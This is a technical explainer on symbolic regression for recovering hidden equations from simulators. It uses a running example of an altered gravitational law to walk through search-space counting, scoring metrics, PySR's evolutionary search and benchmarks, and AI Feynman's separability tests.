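# Recovering Equations from Black-Box Simulators: Symbolic Regression and Language-Model Agents

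## The task: finding the equation inside a simulator

Symbolic regression is a branch of machine learning that searches for a formula to fit a set of data. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula chosen in advance, such as a straight line. Symbolic regression also searches for the formula itself, including which variables appear, which operations join them, and where the constants go. The data usually come from measurements, but they can also come from a black-box simulator, a program that returns outputs for given inputs but whose equations are hidden. The task is then to recover the formula in the code from the simulator's outputs, which are often noisy.

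In fixed-data fitting, which most work on symbolic regression assumes, the method never runs the simulator. It has to find an equation from a table of inputs and outputs that someone generated beforehand. In active experimentation, the method chooses the next inputs based on earlier results. Researchers now give this job to language-model agents, which are language models that act in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) built *NewtonBench* to test such agents on 324 tasks across 12 domains of physics. In the abstract, they criticize earlier benchmarks for reducing discovery to "static function fitting".

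A method may find the equation because it searches well, has better data, or uses prior knowledge. Prior knowledge here means anything that restricts or ranks formulas before the data come in, such as units, a list of allowed operators, or a law remembered from a textbook. A single success rate doesn't separate these causes, so it helps to keep one simple case in mind.

### A running example

Suppose a simulator takes two masses, m1 and m2, and a distance r, and computes a force:

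F = k·m1·m2 / r^1.5

Before returning the force, the program multiplies it by 1 + 0.05z, where z is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. This adds 5% relative Gaussian noise, so about two-thirds of the outputs fall within 5% of the true force. The masses range from 1 to 10 and the distance from 1 to 4, in arbitrary units. The user does not know the constant k.

The formula is Newton's law of gravitation with the exponent on distance changed from 2 to 1.5. It is an altered law, a known physical law changed so that nobody can answer from memory. A person or language model that is given two masses and a distance and writes r² will be wrong.

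An expression tree lays a formula out with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends (the leaves):

```
              ÷
           /     \
          ×       ^
        /   \    / \
       ×    m2  r  1.5
      / \
     k   m1
```

The complexity of a formula is the number of parts it has, usually counted as the nodes in its tree. The running example has a complexity of nine, from four operators and five leaves. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) uses this count and stores each tree as a list, read from the root downwards with the left branch first. The running example becomes [÷, ×, ×, k, m1, m2, ^, r, 1.5], and the length of the list is the complexity.

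The complexity depends on which operators the search can use. With a square root but no power operator, the denominator becomes r·√r and the complexity rises to ten. With only +, −, × and ÷, no expression tree of any size equals r^1.5, so the search cannot recover the exact equation however long it runs.

### How a simulator differs from nature

Simulator outputs in a table look just like laboratory measurements, but the two differ in how the numbers are produced and in what anyone can check afterwards.

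Querying a simulator takes few resources, and a user can repeat the same query. Averaging a hundred calls at the same inputs cuts the 5% noise in the running example to 0.5%. An astronomer, by contrast, cannot repeat a supernova. Benchmarks usually impose some of this scarcity artificially. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), the learner chooses the inputs at which each call evaluates the hidden law, but the number of calls is limited.

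A simulator also has a true equation, which somebody can read in the code to check the method's answer. A formula fitted to observations of nature can't be checked this way. Bartlett and colleagues searched for a formula for the expansion rate of the universe, using supernovae and the ages of old galaxies. They found about 40 formulas that described the data more economically than the Friedmann equation, which standard cosmology uses. Perhaps one of the 40 is right, but more likely the data are too weak to distinguish between them.

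Many simulators solve a differential equation in approximate steps instead of evaluating a closed formula, so their output includes numerical error. For example, a program might simulate exponential decay, dx/dt = −x, using Euler's method, which adds the step size times the current slope at each step. With a step size of 0.1, every step multiplies x by 0.9, so the outputs follow e^(−1.054t) instead of e^(−t). A perfect regression on these outputs gives a decay rate 5% too high, even though they contain no random noise. Averaging repeated runs does not help, because the error is the same every time. The regression recovers the program's behaviour, which differs slightly from the equation the programmer intended.

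### How large the search is

Counting trees shows how quickly the possibilities grow. Take operators that each join two things, as + and × do. A tree with n of them has n + 1 leaves. To count the shapes, put one operator at the root and divide the remaining n − 1 between the left and right branches in every possible way. *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019) derives the result, the Catalan numbers:

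Catalan(n) = (2n)! / ((n + 1)! · n!)

This gives 14 shapes for n = 4, 42 for n = 5 and 16,796 for n = 10. Each operator position can then hold any of p operators, and each leaf any of L symbols, so the number of expressions is

E(n) = Catalan(n) · p^n · L^(n+1)

In the running example, the operators are +, ×, ÷ and power, and the leaves are m1, m2, r and an adjustable constant, so p and L are both 4. The true formula has n = 4 operators, and there are about 3.7 million expressions of that size. There are about 1.8×10^8 at n = 5 and about 7×10^16 at n = 10. A computer that tests a million formulas a second would take three minutes to test every expression at n = 5 and more than two thousand years at n = 10. For large n, each additional operator multiplies the total by nearly 64.

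These totals include many duplicates. The product k·m1·m2 corresponds to 12 different trees, depending on the order of the factors and on which pair is multiplied first. Bartlett and colleagues measured how much removing such duplicates shrinks a search. For formulas in one variable with up to ten nodes, a naive estimate gave 168 million candidates. Only 5.2 million of these were valid trees, and only 134,234 were distinct functions. This reduction makes a complete search possible for short formulas.

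But it does not stop the growth. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) points out that the computing budget limits how complex an equation an exhaustive search can reach, and that adding operators lowers this limit. Most programs therefore sample the space instead of listing it. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) describes the tradeoff as one between checking every expression in a restricted space, as exhaustive methods do, and searching only part of a nearly complete space, as evolutionary methods do.

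### What the hardness proof does and does not imply

A better algorithm probably can't avoid this growth in every case. Virgolin and Pissis proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (2022) that symbolic regression is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find the best formula for every data set in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

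The proof starts from unbounded subset sum, the known hard problem of deciding whether copies of given whole numbers can add up to a target. Virgolin and Pissis turn each instance of the problem into a table with a single row, where the inputs are the given numbers, the output is the target, and + is the only operator allowed. For inputs 6, 10 and 15, the formula x1 + x2 + x3 exactly fits an output of 31, but no formula fits an output of 29. A fast method that found the best formula for every such table would therefore also solve every instance of unbounded subset sum. The proof still holds when formulas can include free constants, because adding a second row of zeros stops a constant from helping.

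A one-row table with addition as its only operator is very different from the output of a physics simulator. The theorem is about the worst case, and it leaves open whether the tables scientists work with are hard. The worst cases also need numbers with a great many digits, because a simple table-filling algorithm solves subset sum quickly when the target is a modest number. Virgolin and Pissis say that variants met in practice may differ, and that it would be worth looking for polynomial-time algorithms for some of them.

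Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, object that the proof covers only linear sums and leaves out expressions such as sin(cos(x²)). This is a fair point about the theorem's relevance, but it does not refute the theorem, because a problem is NP-hard if some family of its instances is. Their own proof covers richer expressions by treating a formula as a tree inside a very large graph. However, the steps they write out turn symbolic regression into a graph problem that is hard in general. This does not show that symbolic regression is hard, because a hard problem can have easy special cases. A hardness proof has to turn a known hard problem into symbolic regression.

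There is good evidence that many physics formulas are such easy cases. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 120 equations of the AI Feynman benchmark, most of them from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, using noise-free data. The longest has 40 nodes, and labeling the nodes of that one tree alone gives about 1.4×10^32 candidates. The program avoids going through them by testing whether the unknown function splits into parts with fewer variables, a structure that a subset-sum table lacks, and then solving the parts.

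### What counts as success

Exact recovery, which some papers call symbolic accuracy, means finding a formula algebraically equivalent to the true one, usually ignoring the values of constants. In the running example, any value of k is accepted. The exponent is also a number in the tree, but it has to count as part of the form because it alone distinguishes this law from Newton's. A scorer must then decide whether a fitted exponent of 1.49 is close enough.

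Checking whether two equations are equivalent is hard because the same function can be written in endless ways. Many benchmarks now use a language model to judge equivalence. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o compare each answer with the true equation after removing the constants. Two of the authors checked 130 of the problems by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 94.6% of them. That is good enough to compare methods whose scores are far apart, but a gap of two or three points could come from the judge's errors.

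Predictive error is the distance between a formula's predictions and true outputs on data not used for fitting. A common measure is the normalised mean squared error:

NMSE = Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true output for test point i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the mean of the true outputs. A perfect formula scores 0, and always predicting the mean scores 1. Squaring gives the largest outputs the most weight, so in the running example the score depends mostly on heavy masses at short range. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses a different measure for the altered laws of NewtonBench, the root mean squared difference between log(ŷ + 1) and log(y + 1). For outputs well above 1, this measure depends mainly on the ratio of prediction to truth, so a 10% error counts about the same for a large force as for a larger one.

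Predictive error and exact recovery can come apart badly. Consider this rival to the true law:

F = 0.343·k·m1·m2·(r + 2) / r²

Between r = 1 and r = 4, the rival stays within 3% of the true force, which is less than the noise on a single output. With inputs spread evenly over the ranges above, its NMSE against noise-free outputs is about 0.0007, while the true law scores about 0.005 if the test outputs carry the 5% noise. But the rival has the wrong form, and it is 30% too high at r = 10 and three and a half times too high at r = 100. A fixed table that stops at r = 4 doesn't reveal this error, but a method that can choose its inputs needs only a query or two to find it, provided that it tries a large r and the simulator accepts the value.

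Real benchmark results also show that a formula can fit well and have the wrong form. On the 36 chemistry problems in the tests by Shojaee and colleagues, formulas that GPT-3.5-turbo proposed without seeing the data reached an NMSE of 0.0023, but none had the right form. Despite the low average error, the formula stayed within 10% of the true value at every test point on only three of the problems.

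*Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) argues against requiring exact recovery, because that requirement matches neither what the algorithms optimise nor how people use them in practice. The argument is right for someone who wants a quick substitute for a slow program, and the rival formula above would be good enough for that between 1 and 4. It is less convincing when the aim is to learn which law the simulator contains.

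Accuracy also has to compete with simplicity, since a long enough formula can fit any table, noise included. Ibata and colleagues write the aim as a single quantity to minimise, the squared error plus λ·C(f), where C(f) is the complexity of the formula f and λ sets the price of each extra part. The alternative is to keep the two apart and report a Pareto front, the set of formulas for which no other formula is both simpler and more accurate. (A formula that ties on one count and loses on the other drops out too.) Here are six candidates for the running example, where c is a constant set to its best value in each row:

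| Formula | Complexity | NMSE, noise-free outputs | On the front of these six |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1 | yes |
| c·m1/r | 5 | 0.40 | yes |
| c·m1·m2/r | 7 | 0.061 | yes |
| c·m1·m2/r² | 9 | 0.045 | no |
| c·m1·m2/r^1.5 | 9 | 0 | yes |
| c·m1·m2·(r + 2)/r² | 13 | 0.0007 | no |

The true law keeps two other candidates off the front: Newton's form, which is just as short but fits worse, and the rival with r + 2, which is longer and also fits worse. If the power operator is removed and r² is written as r·r, the search can no longer express the true law. That law then disappears from the table, and the rival moves onto the front. A front can therefore look normal even when the search never included the right answer.

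A Pareto front also doesn't determine which of its formulas to choose. In this example, the choice is easy without noise because the error falls to zero at nine nodes. With noise, the error levels off above zero, and longer formulas get slightly below that level on the fitting data by fitting the noise. Bartlett and colleagues complain that there are almost as many rules for making this choice as there are symbolic regression programs.

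### BACON, genetic programming and Eureqa

Programs that search for equations are older than the term "symbolic regression". *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with BACON, which Pat Langley described in 1977. BACON examined two variables at a time, with the others held constant, and used if–then rules to build new terms from old ones until it found one whose value stayed constant. To find Kepler's third law from the planets' distances D and periods P, it formed D/P, then D²/P, and multiplied the two to get D³/P², which was constant within a set tolerance.

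The same kind of steps would work on the running example. With the masses fixed, F·r falls as r grows and F·r² rises, so the next step is to multiply them. The product, F²·r³, is constant, which is the 1.5 power law in another form. The test for constancy would need a generous tolerance, because squaring F roughly doubles the 5% noise.

Kramer and colleagues call BACON's need to hold everything else constant a strong assumption, since many experiments do not allow it. In a simulator it is easy. BACON also prompted its users to record missing data, an early hint of active experimentation, although discovery systems of that period generally relied on a human to supply the data table.

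John Koza usually gets the credit for symbolic regression. His method, genetic programming, starts with a population of random expression trees. It swaps and replaces their branches at random, scores each new tree on the data, and keeps the better ones with higher probability. It doesn't require hand-written rules for building terms or data from controlled experiments, but it cannot guarantee that it has found the best formula.

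Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University popularised the approach in 2009 with Eureqa, a program that evolved formulas and was initially free to download. From recordings of pendulums, it rediscovered conservation laws and the energy functions (Hamiltonians and Lagrangians) from which physicists derive equations of motion. Eureqa later became a commercial product. Ibata and colleagues place PySR, now a popular open-source program, in the same line of work. PySR also evolves a population of trees, but it fits their constants by numerical optimisation and returns a Pareto front.

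## PySR: evolving a population of formulas

PySR is a genetic programming system adapted to scientific data. Miles Cranmer first released it in 2020. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) gives pseudocode for every step. The program has changed since then, so the default settings below come from PySR's *API Reference* unless otherwise noted. Users call PySR from Python, but the search runs in Julia, a faster language.

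### Choosing a parent and changing it

The search starts with separate populations of small random formulas. The 2023 paper used 40 populations of 1,000 formulas, and the current default is 31 populations of 27. Every population then repeats the same cycle many times.

The cycle begins with a tournament. PySR draws 15 formulas at random from the population and ranks them by their error on the data, adjusted for complexity as described below. The best of the 15 wins with probability p = 0.982. If it loses, the second best wins with the same probability, and so on down the ranking, so the formula in nth place wins with probability p(1 − p)^(n−1). In a population of 27, the best formula is left out of 44% of the draws, which gives weaker formulas some chance to breed.

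PySR copies the winner and makes a random change to the copy. About half of these mutations are tree rotations, which regroup a formula without changing its parts, such as turning (a × b) + c into a × (b + c). Another 29% add an operator at the root or at a leaf, and 10% replace a branch with a single constant or variable. Most of the rest replace one operator with another, swap an operator's two arguments, change the variable at a leaf, or rescale a constant. Very rarely, PySR replaces the whole formula with a newly generated one.

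About one time in 40, PySR uses crossover instead. It holds two tournaments and swaps a random branch of one winner with a random branch of the other. For example, if the parents are c·m1/r^1.5 and c·m1·m2/r, swapping r^1.5 with r makes one of the children c·m1·m2/r^1.5, which has the form of the running example's true law.

Each child replaces the oldest formula in its population, whereas a simpler evolutionary algorithm would replace the worst. No formula can stay in the population indefinitely because of one early success, and it has to keep winning tournaments to pass anything on to later formulas. Cranmer borrowed this rule from work on evolving neural network designs, where it kept the search from settling too early. PySR also saves the most accurate formula found so far at each complexity in a "hall of fame", so the best formulas aren't lost.

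In the 2023 version, a mutated child also had to pass an acceptance test based on simulated annealing, a technique that tolerates bad changes early in a search and fewer of them later. PySR accepted the child with probability

q = exp(−(L* − L) / (αT)) · f(C) / f(C*)

Here L and C are the loss (the error on the data) and complexity of the parent, L* and C* are those of the child, and f measures how common each complexity has recently been. The temperature T falls from 1 to 0 during a round, and α was 0.1. For example, if a mutation raises the loss from 0.07 to 0.27, the exponential is 0.14 at the start of the round and 0.02 halfway through. The paper's prose calls this a probability of rejection, but the pseudocode uses it as a probability of acceptance, which is the reading that makes sense. Cranmer found that annealing could speed up the search significantly. It is now off by default, so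 PySR no longer rejects a child for fitting worse than its parent and instead relies on the tournaments to remove poorly fitting formulas.

### Simplifying, fitting constants and migrating

Each round of evolution lasts roughly a thousand mutations per population. After each round, PySR simplifies the formulas with a few algebraic rules and then fits their constants. Cranmer calls this the evolve-simplify-optimize loop.

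PySR leaves simplification until the end because it can reach some useful formulas only through a redundant one. Cranmer's example is x·x − x·x, which one more mutation can turn into x·x − x·y. Simplifying it immediately would reduce it to zero, and that mutation would no longer be possible.

PySR fits a formula's constants with BFGS, a standard numerical method that adjusts them all together, using the slope of the error to reduce it. Without BFGS, evolution would have to find a number such as 1.5 through repeated random changes. The 2023 pseudocode fits the constants of every formula in every round. Under the current defaults, each formula has a 14% chance of having its constants fitted in each round, so PySR can discard a formula with the right form but bad constants before fitting them.

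Finally, in a step called migration, PySR overwrites about 6% of each population with formulas from the hall of fame and a much smaller share with formulas from other populations. Between migrations the populations evolve separately, so they can develop different forms of formulas and PySR can spread the work over many processors.

### The complexity penalty and the score

PySR can add a fixed price per node to the error, but by default it relies on a penalty that adapts to the population:

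ℓ(E) = ℓ_pred(E) · exp(frecency[C(E)])

Here ℓ_pred is the prediction error of formula E, and C(E) is its complexity. "Frecency", a blend of frequency and recency, is the number of formulas of that complexity in a moving time window, divided by a constant the user can tune. If the frecency is 1.0 at nine nodes and 0.2 at eleven, a nine-node formula needs an error 2.2 times lower to beat an eleven-node one in a tournament. The penalty is larger for any complexity that many recent formulas share, whether low or high. Cranmer had the impression that this helps when a search has specialised in the wrong form and can only make small changes to it.

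This penalty shapes the search but does not choose the answer. PySR returns the whole Pareto front and marks one formula on it, using a score:

scoreᵢ = −(ln Lᵢ − ln Lᵢ₋₁) / (Cᵢ − Cᵢ₋₁)

The score is the drop in the logarithm of the loss per added node, compared with the next simpler formula on the front. The default rule first discards every formula whose loss is more than 1.5 times the lowest loss, and then picks the highest score among those left. Here is the running example again, this time with the 5% noise in the data and the loss expressed as NMSE:

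| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1.0 | – |
| c·m1/r | 5 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| c·m1·m2/r | 7 | 0.066 | 0.90 |
| c·m1·m2/r^1.5 | 9 | 0.0048 | 1.3 |
| a longer formula that also fits some of the noise | 15 | 0.0046 | 0.006 |

Only the last two formulas pass the first test, and the true law has a much higher score than the other. Selecting on accuracy alone would have picked the wrong formula.

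### One lineage, from r to r^1.5

Suppose that one population contains c·m1·m2/r, which has the masses right and the power of r wrong. This is one route to the true law, with k the simulator's own constant:

| Change | Formula | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.78k·m1·m2/r | 0.066 |
| Add an operator at the leaf r | 0.78k·m1·m2/(r·r) | 0.27 |
| Fit the constant | 1.18k·m1·m2/(r·r) | 0.050 |
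| Swap × for a power | 1.18k·m1·m2/r^r | 0.20 |
| Replace the upper r with a constant | 1.18k·m1·m2/r^1.2 | 0.27 |
| Fit both constants | k·m1·m2/r^1.5 | 0.0048 |

All three mutations make the fit worse, and only fitting the constants improves it. Just before the last step, the formula has the right form but a loss four times that of the starting formula. A search that kept only improvements would never get through this sequence. PySR can, but any single attempt will probably fail, because the poor intermediate formulas have to win tournaments or survive until the next fitting step. A default run makes up for this by making a few million mutations. There are also shorter routes, such as turning r directly into r raised to a random constant.

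The fitted exponent won't be exactly 1.5. With 200 rows of data, its standard error is about 0.02, so 1.48 or 1.52 would be unsurprising.

### What the user has to decide

**Operators.** By default PySR searches with +, −, × and ÷ only, which rules out the true law of the running example. What comes back instead is a good imitation, such as

F = 2.65·k·m1·m2 / (r·(r + 1.7))

This formula has eleven nodes and a loss of 0.0053, slightly above the 0.0048 that noise alone produces. Its score is 1.1, nearly as high as the true law's in the table above, so the output shows no sign of a problem. But at r = 100 the formula gives about a quarter of the true force.

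Adding every available operator doesn't work well either, because each one enlarges the search space. In PySR's *Tuning and Workflow Tips*, Cranmer advises using only the operators that seem necessary and avoiding redundant ones, such as a square alongside a general power. When PySR succeeds with a short, well-chosen list, that success is partly due to the user's prior knowledge.

**Nesting limits.** The user can limit the size of the expression inside an operator and forbid certain operators from being nested. Cranmer typically allows only a single variable or constant as an exponent and bans sines inside sines. The running example satisfies both rules. A law with an exponent of 1 + z, where z is a variable, would break the first.

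**Node complexity.** Each node adds 1 to a formula's complexity unless the user changes that value. Cranmer suggests a higher value for operators the user dislikes, such as the power operator, and this can change which formula PySR selects. If a power counts as 4, the true law has a complexity of 12 and the imitation above still has 11. Both are then on the front, but the true law is only slightly more accurate than the imitation, so its score drops to 0.1 and the default rule picks the imitation.

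**Loss function.** The default loss is mean squared error, which suits noise of the same size everywhere. Absolute error is less sensitive to outliers. PySR's *Features and Options* shows how to weight each row by the inverse square of its uncertainty. These weights are appropriate for the running example because its noise grows with the force. They cut the standard error of the exponent from about 0.02 to 0.01.

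**Denoising.** PySR can smooth the data before the search by fitting a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with its own noise estimate. That estimate assumes the noise level is the same across the whole table, which is wrong for the running example. The option is off by default, and Cranmer never uses it. Someone with access to the simulator can average repeated calls instead.

PySR limits formulas to 30 nodes by default. Cranmer recommends setting the limit a little above the expected length, to leave room for detours like the one in the lineage. The search has no natural stopping point. It can appear to settle and then find a new family of formulas, so Cranmer lets final runs continue for up to a week.

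### EmpiricalBench: nine historical laws

Cranmer introduced a benchmark, *EmpiricalBench*, in the 2023 description of PySR. Earlier tests often used invented formulas with clean data, or supplied physical constants as if they were inputs. *EmpiricalBench* contains nine laws that scientists first found by fitting data, and the program has to find the constants. Some of the data sets are historical, such as Edwin Hubble's 1929 measurements of galaxies. For the others, Cranmer generated data from the law and added noise.

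Cranmer ran six programs five times on each law, with eight processor cores and up to an hour per run. Besides PySR, they were Operon, which also uses genetic programming; DSR, which trains a neural network to write formulas by rewarding good fits; QLattice, a closed-source program that samples formulas from a learned distribution; EQL, a neural network built from mathematical functions; and SR-Transformer, a network trained in advance on billions of synthetic formulas. Cranmer checked every Pareto front by eye and counted a run as a success if the true law was anywhere on the front, so the test did not depend on a rule for picking one formula.

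The table gives the number of successes out of five. EQL and SR-Transformer had none. The row counts and noise levels come from *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that reused the data.

| Law | Data | PySR | DSR | Operon | QLattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble (galaxy speed and distance) | 32 rows, historical | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kepler's third law | 6 rows, historical | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
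| Newton's gravitation | 30 rows, 10% noise | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Planck (thermal radiation) | 100 rows, 10% noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leavitt (pulsating stars) | 26 rows, historical | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Schechter (galaxy brightness) | 27 rows, 20% noise | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bode (planet distances) | 8 rows, historical | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Ideal gas law | 30 rows, 10% noise | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rydberg (spectral lines) | 50 rows, 1% noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
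| Total of 45 | | 35 | 22 | 9 | 5 |

PySR clearly did best, but its lead over DSR was partly due to reliability. Seventeen of DSR's 45 runs crashed or returned no usable formula. Of the 28 that finished, 22 were correct, about the same rate as PySR's 35 out of 45. Cranmer deliberately counted crashes as failures because stability matters to users, but acknowledged that an author is more likely to have their own program running smoothly. The test also covered only nine laws, and Cranmer built PySR, designed the test and judged the answers.

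No program recovered Planck's law or Rydberg's formula. These are the longest formulas in the set, at about 14 and 13 nodes, and the others need at most about ten. The data for Rydberg's formula had the least noise of the generated data sets, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Releases and tests since 2023

The 2023 results describe an older version of PySR. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pysr*, version 1.0 retuned the default settings, added tree rotation, and raised the default maximum size from 20 nodes to 30. It also introduced templates, which let a user fix part of a formula and have PySR find the rest. For large tables, PySR scores formulas on a random subset of rows. Since version 1.5, it has kept the same subset for a whole round, so a formula can't win a tournament just because it was scored on an easier subset. In May 2026, Cranmer, Ashok and colleagues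 released a second alpha of version 2 (*MilesCranmer/PySR*, 2026), mostly with fixes and compatibility work.

The documentation now includes a file of instructions for AI agents that use PySR. A language model can also take over the user's decisions. Xie, Li and colleagues built such a system in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026).

In a larger test than EmpiricalBench, Aldeia and colleagues ran 25 methods, including PySR, 30 times each on 12 data sets that included the nine EmpiricalBench laws. Only one method, ITEA, recovered a law, and it was Leavitt's. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Aldeia and colleagues first standardised the data, shifting and rescaling each variable to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which changes the formula a method has to find. Kepler's law, P = c·a^1.5, has five nodes. After standardisation it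 becomes P = A·(a + B)^1.5 − D, with nine nodes and two extra constants to fit to six rows of data. PySR also returned one formula per run in this test, instead of a whole front. The result mainly shows how sensitive these methods are to how the data is prepared, and is little evidence of whether PySR has got better or worse since 2023.

PySR's measured recovery rate also depends on how the test is scored. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* retested PySR's search engine on 117 physics formulas with realistic ranges and constants, and accepted any equivalent form of similar length. The recovery rate was 44.7%, compared with 26.7% in an earlier test of the same problems. Part of the gain comes from a size limit rather than fairer scoring. The retest set the maximum size for each problem to 1.5 times the length of the true formula, which a user with an unknown law couldn't do. PySR recovered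 86% of the easy formulas and 17% of the hard ones.

*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test, which ran PySR and four other symbolic regression programs with default settings on 1,000 formulas that nobody outside the project has seen. PySR recovered 29% of the formulas, and the runner-up recovered 5%.

### Where the search breaks down

Formula length is the main obstacle for PySR. On the Feynman physics equations, Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that it recovered nearly all formulas with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. More noise lowered the recovery rate and more data raised it, but these effects were smaller than that of length. On 40 of those equations, cutting the data from 80 points per input variable to 5 lowered recovery only from 100% to 96.5%. In these tests, the search was what limited recovery, and better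 data could not have made up for it.

Extra variables make the search harder even if the law doesn't use them. If the simulator in the running example also took 20 irrelevant inputs, there would be 24 possible leaves instead of four, and the number of expressions with four operators would rise from 3.7 million to about 29 billion. PySR's *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data* says that symbolic regression works best on data with few dimensions. PySR can discard variables beforehand by training a different kind of model to rank them, but Cranmer does not find this very useful. With a simulator, you can check each variable more directly by changing one input at a time and seeing whether the output changes.

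Two runs on the same table can also return different formulas, because every tournament and mutation is random. To get the same result twice, the user has to fix the random seed, turn on a deterministic mode and turn off parallel processing, since populations that run in parallel finish in an unpredictable order. How much the randomness matters depends on the problem. In EmpiricalBench, PySR recovered each law in either all five runs or none. In the ERBench tests, its recovery rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of four percentage points, or about 40 formulas in 1,000.

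Running several seeds and comparing their fronts is a sensible precaution, and disagreement between the fronts is a good reason for doubt. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because without a power operator every seed could arrive at the same wrong formula that closely approximates r^1.5.

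## AI Feynman: breaking a formula into simpler parts

PySR has most trouble with long formulas and extra variables. AI Feynman, which the physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, tries to avoid long searches. It looks for ways to split the unknown formula into shorter formulas with fewer variables, then solves each separately.

In the running example, about 3.7 million expressions have as many operators as the true law. Suppose we knew that the force is a function of the product p = m1·m2 multiplied by a function of r. A program would then only have to find c·p and r^c, where c stands for any constant. Each has one operator. With one variable, one constant and four possible operators, there are 16 expressions of that size, so the program would have 32 candidates to check instead of 3.7 million. The difficulty is finding how a formula splits without already knowing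 the formula.

### The steps of the 2020 algorithm

Newton's law of gravitation, written with the coordinates of the two masses, is one of the equations that AI Feynman solved:

F = G·m1·m2 / ((x2 − x1)² + (y2 − y1)² + (z2 − z1)²)

The table has nine input columns, because the gravitational constant G counts as an input and varies from row to row.

AI Feynman starts with dimensional analysis. The user supplies the units of every column, and the program combines the columns into ratios that have no units. Here it divides m2 by m1, the other five coordinates by x1, and the force by G·m1²/x1². That leaves six inputs, and the function to find becomes

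a / ((b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²)

where a is m2/m1, b is x2/x1, and the other letters are the y and z coordinates divided by x1. This step does nothing for the running example, because the user doesn't know k or its units. If k were a column with known units, the units alone would give away the exponent 1.5.

Next, the program tries to fit a polynomial, by default up to degree four. This is fast because the coefficients solve a set of linear equations. If no polynomial fits, the program tries formulas by brute force, starting with the simplest and rejecting any formula as soon as its error on any row exceeds a threshold. Neither step works on the function above, which is not a polynomial and is too long for brute force.

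AI Feynman then trains a neural network to imitate the unknown function and runs tests on the network. Here the tests show that the function depends on c and d only through their difference, and on e and f only through theirs. Replacing each pair with its difference leaves four inputs. Another test shows that a multiplies everything else, so the program splits the table in two, one for the factor that depends on a and one for the rest.

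AI Feynman runs both tables through the procedure from the start. Polynomial fitting immediately solves the factor a. The other factor is 1/((b − 1)² + g² + h²), where g and h are the two differences, and it is not a polynomial. But AI Feynman also tries simple transformations of the output, and the reciprocal of this factor is a polynomial of degree two, so the original nine-variable problem reduces to two polynomial fits.

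### The symmetry and separability tests

The 2020 version tests for two kinds of structure. A symmetry means that two variables enter the formula only through one combination, which can then replace them. Separability means that the formula is a sum or product of parts with no variables in common. In this table, s is any shift or scale factor, and (a, b) is a fixed reference point:

| Structure of f(x, y) | Test |
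|---|---|
| depends only on x − y | f(x + s, y + s) = f(x, y) |
| depends only on x + y | f(x + s, y − s) = f(x, y) |
| depends only on x/y | f(s·x, s·y) = f(x, y) |
| depends only on x·y | f(s·x, y/s) = f(x, y) |
| g(x) + h(y) | f(x, y) + f(a, b) = f(x, b) + f(a, y) |
| g(x)·h(y) | f(x, y)·f(a, b) = f(x, b)·f(a, y) |

The last test works because both sides equal g(x)·h(y)·g(a)·h(b) when f is a product. To try it on the running example, set k and m2 to 1, so that the force is f(m1, r) = m1/r^1.5. Take m1 = 2 and r = 4, with (1, 1) as the reference point:

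- f(2, 4)·f(1, 1) = 0.25 × 1 = 0.25
- f(2, 1)·f(1, 4) = 2 × 0.125 = 0.25

The two sides agree here and would agree at any other point, so the mass and the distance separate into factors. The additive test fails because 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, while 2 + 0.125 = 2.125. The two masses also pass the product test, since doubling m1 and halving m2 leaves the force unchanged. With these two results, the program can reduce the problem to c·p and r^c.

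These tests miss some structures. A function of x − 2y fails the first test in the table, because adding the same amount to x and y changes x − 2y. In (x + y)·(y + z), y appears in both factors, so the variables can't be split into a separate group for each factor. *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression* (2026) criticizes AI Feynman for both limitations and derives broader tests intended to cover such cases.

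### Where the missing values come from

The separability test needs the force at four points that form a rectangle: (2, 4), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 4). A table of randomly chosen inputs almost never contains four such points, since no two rows are likely to have exactly the same distance. The neural network estimates the force at the missing corners from the rows that the table does have. Its estimates also become the data for the smaller problems.

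With a simulator, the user can run the program at the four corners and compare the products instead of guessing. In the running example, 5% noise on each output makes the ratio of the products uncertain by about 10%. Averaging repeated calls can reduce this uncertainty.

Some methods build on this. *Symbolic Regression via Control Variable Genetic Programming* (2023) assumes a "data oracle", a source that returns a noisy output while holding any chosen inputs fixed. The method first finds a formula with one variable free, then frees the others one at a time, extending the formula each time, much as BACON did with hand-written rules. The paper attributes the method's success mainly to this design of experiments. *Vertical Symbolic Regression* (2023) turns the procedure into a framework that can use other symbolic regression programs to fit the formulas.

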